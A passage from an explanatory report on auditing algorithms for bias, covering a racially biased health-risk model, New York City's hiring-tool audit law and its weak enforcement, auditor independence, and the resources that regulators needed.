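The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, but real software has to predict future need, so an actual fix would achieve less. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic illness. The software's developer confirmed the bias on its own data. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

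An auditor who checked only whether the software did what its developer intended would have missed this problem. The researchers found it because they could compare the outcome the software predicted with a second outcome, illness. Similarly, if the hypothetical lender used a model that predicts profit, an auditor could compare its predictions with whether applicants could afford their repayments.

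The study also prompted New York State's financial and health regulators to write to UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, in October 2019. They demanded that it show the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The main result is the disparate impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group.

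For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers broke no law because they don't use such tools, but an outsider can't tell which ones.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people's conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this definition, so a company whose recruiters also read CVs can conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything.

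Publishing can also be riskier than staying silent. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.5, but rejected candidates could use the published figure in a discrimination case. The penalties are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and lawyers may well advise an employer with poor results to risk these penalties rather than publish.

The city's consumer and worker protection department relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints in the first two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about. Operators also misdirected 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about such tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and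 found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

### Who pays the auditor and chooses the data

Under New York City's rules, an auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

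The client also supplies the data. Many vendors commission a single audit of their tool, using pooled data from several employers. Suppose one employer selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. If the vendor's other customers select 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.95. The first employer may rely on the pooled figure if its own data were in the pool.

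For tools that give a score, the rules compare how often each group scores above the median, but employers usually interview far fewer than half of applicants. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews the top 20 and 14 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 6/14, or 0.43. The audit would correctly report 0.92, but it should have measured the ratio at the employer's cutoff for interviews instead of at the median.

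The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent checks found that 59% did.

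For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent someone to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced pollution. The researchers made several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Hiring audits also leave more room for dispute than air measurements, because auditors can argue about which ratio to calculate more easily than about a particulate meter's reading. A city could still copy all of these changes by charging employers a fee, assigning the auditors itself, and repeating a sample of audits from the raw data.

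*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommends similar reforms for AI audits: accrediting auditors, creating a board to oversee them, and giving independent auditors protected access to systems. New York City could also require every employer that uses a hiring tool, including those that consider themselves exempt, to file a statement with the city. Inspectors would then know whom to check, and an employer that didn't publish an audit would have to defend its reasons.

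### Staff, skills and time

The routes made very different demands on the people who did the checking:

| Examination | Main skills | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US credit models | Data science, economics, law and bank supervision | Not published |
| Earnest | Legal investigation and reading of internal records | Not published; settled almost eight years after the college default rate was dropped |
| UK recruitment tools | Data protection auditing | About nine months of audits |
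| Uber | Legal and technical investigation in two countries | Six years from complaint to fine |
| Facebook advertisements | Buying advertisements and comparing the audiences | 20 months from complaint to the Dutch finding, 28 to the French one |
| New York City's law | Reading employers' websites, for the checks on compliance | Two complaints in two years |

The US examinations needed the widest range of skills. The bureau had set up a programme to recruit technologists, who worked with its examiners, lawyers and economists. Few equality bodies could assemble such a team. But the software for finding fairer models is public, so a state regulator with two or three good data scientists and a lender's training data could repeat much of the work.

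The Uber case took the longest. A French human rights organisation filed the original complaint for 21 drivers on 12 June 2020, according to an earlier decision by the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Another 151 drivers joined later. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The same complaint led to fines of €10 million and €290 million for other violations, so the authority didn't spend all six years on automated decisions. Even so, a driver who lost income in 2018 waited eight years for a finding, and the appeal is still to come.

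Testing from outside required the least money and expertise, but the equality bodies took much longer to decide than Global Witness took to run its advertisements. In New York City, the comptroller's auditors found most of the possible violations without examining any models. The city's department could have done the same, so it needed staff with time to look more than it needed data scientists.

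European data protection authorities also have more cases than they can handle quickly. PPC Land reports that the European Data Protection Board warned in July 2026 that complaints, partly driven by AI, were straining its members' resources. The Board asked the European Commission for a legal basis to share information with regulators in other fields. With that basis, a data protection authority that found signs of sex discrimination in a hiring tool could pass its evidence to an equality body, which would not have to start again.
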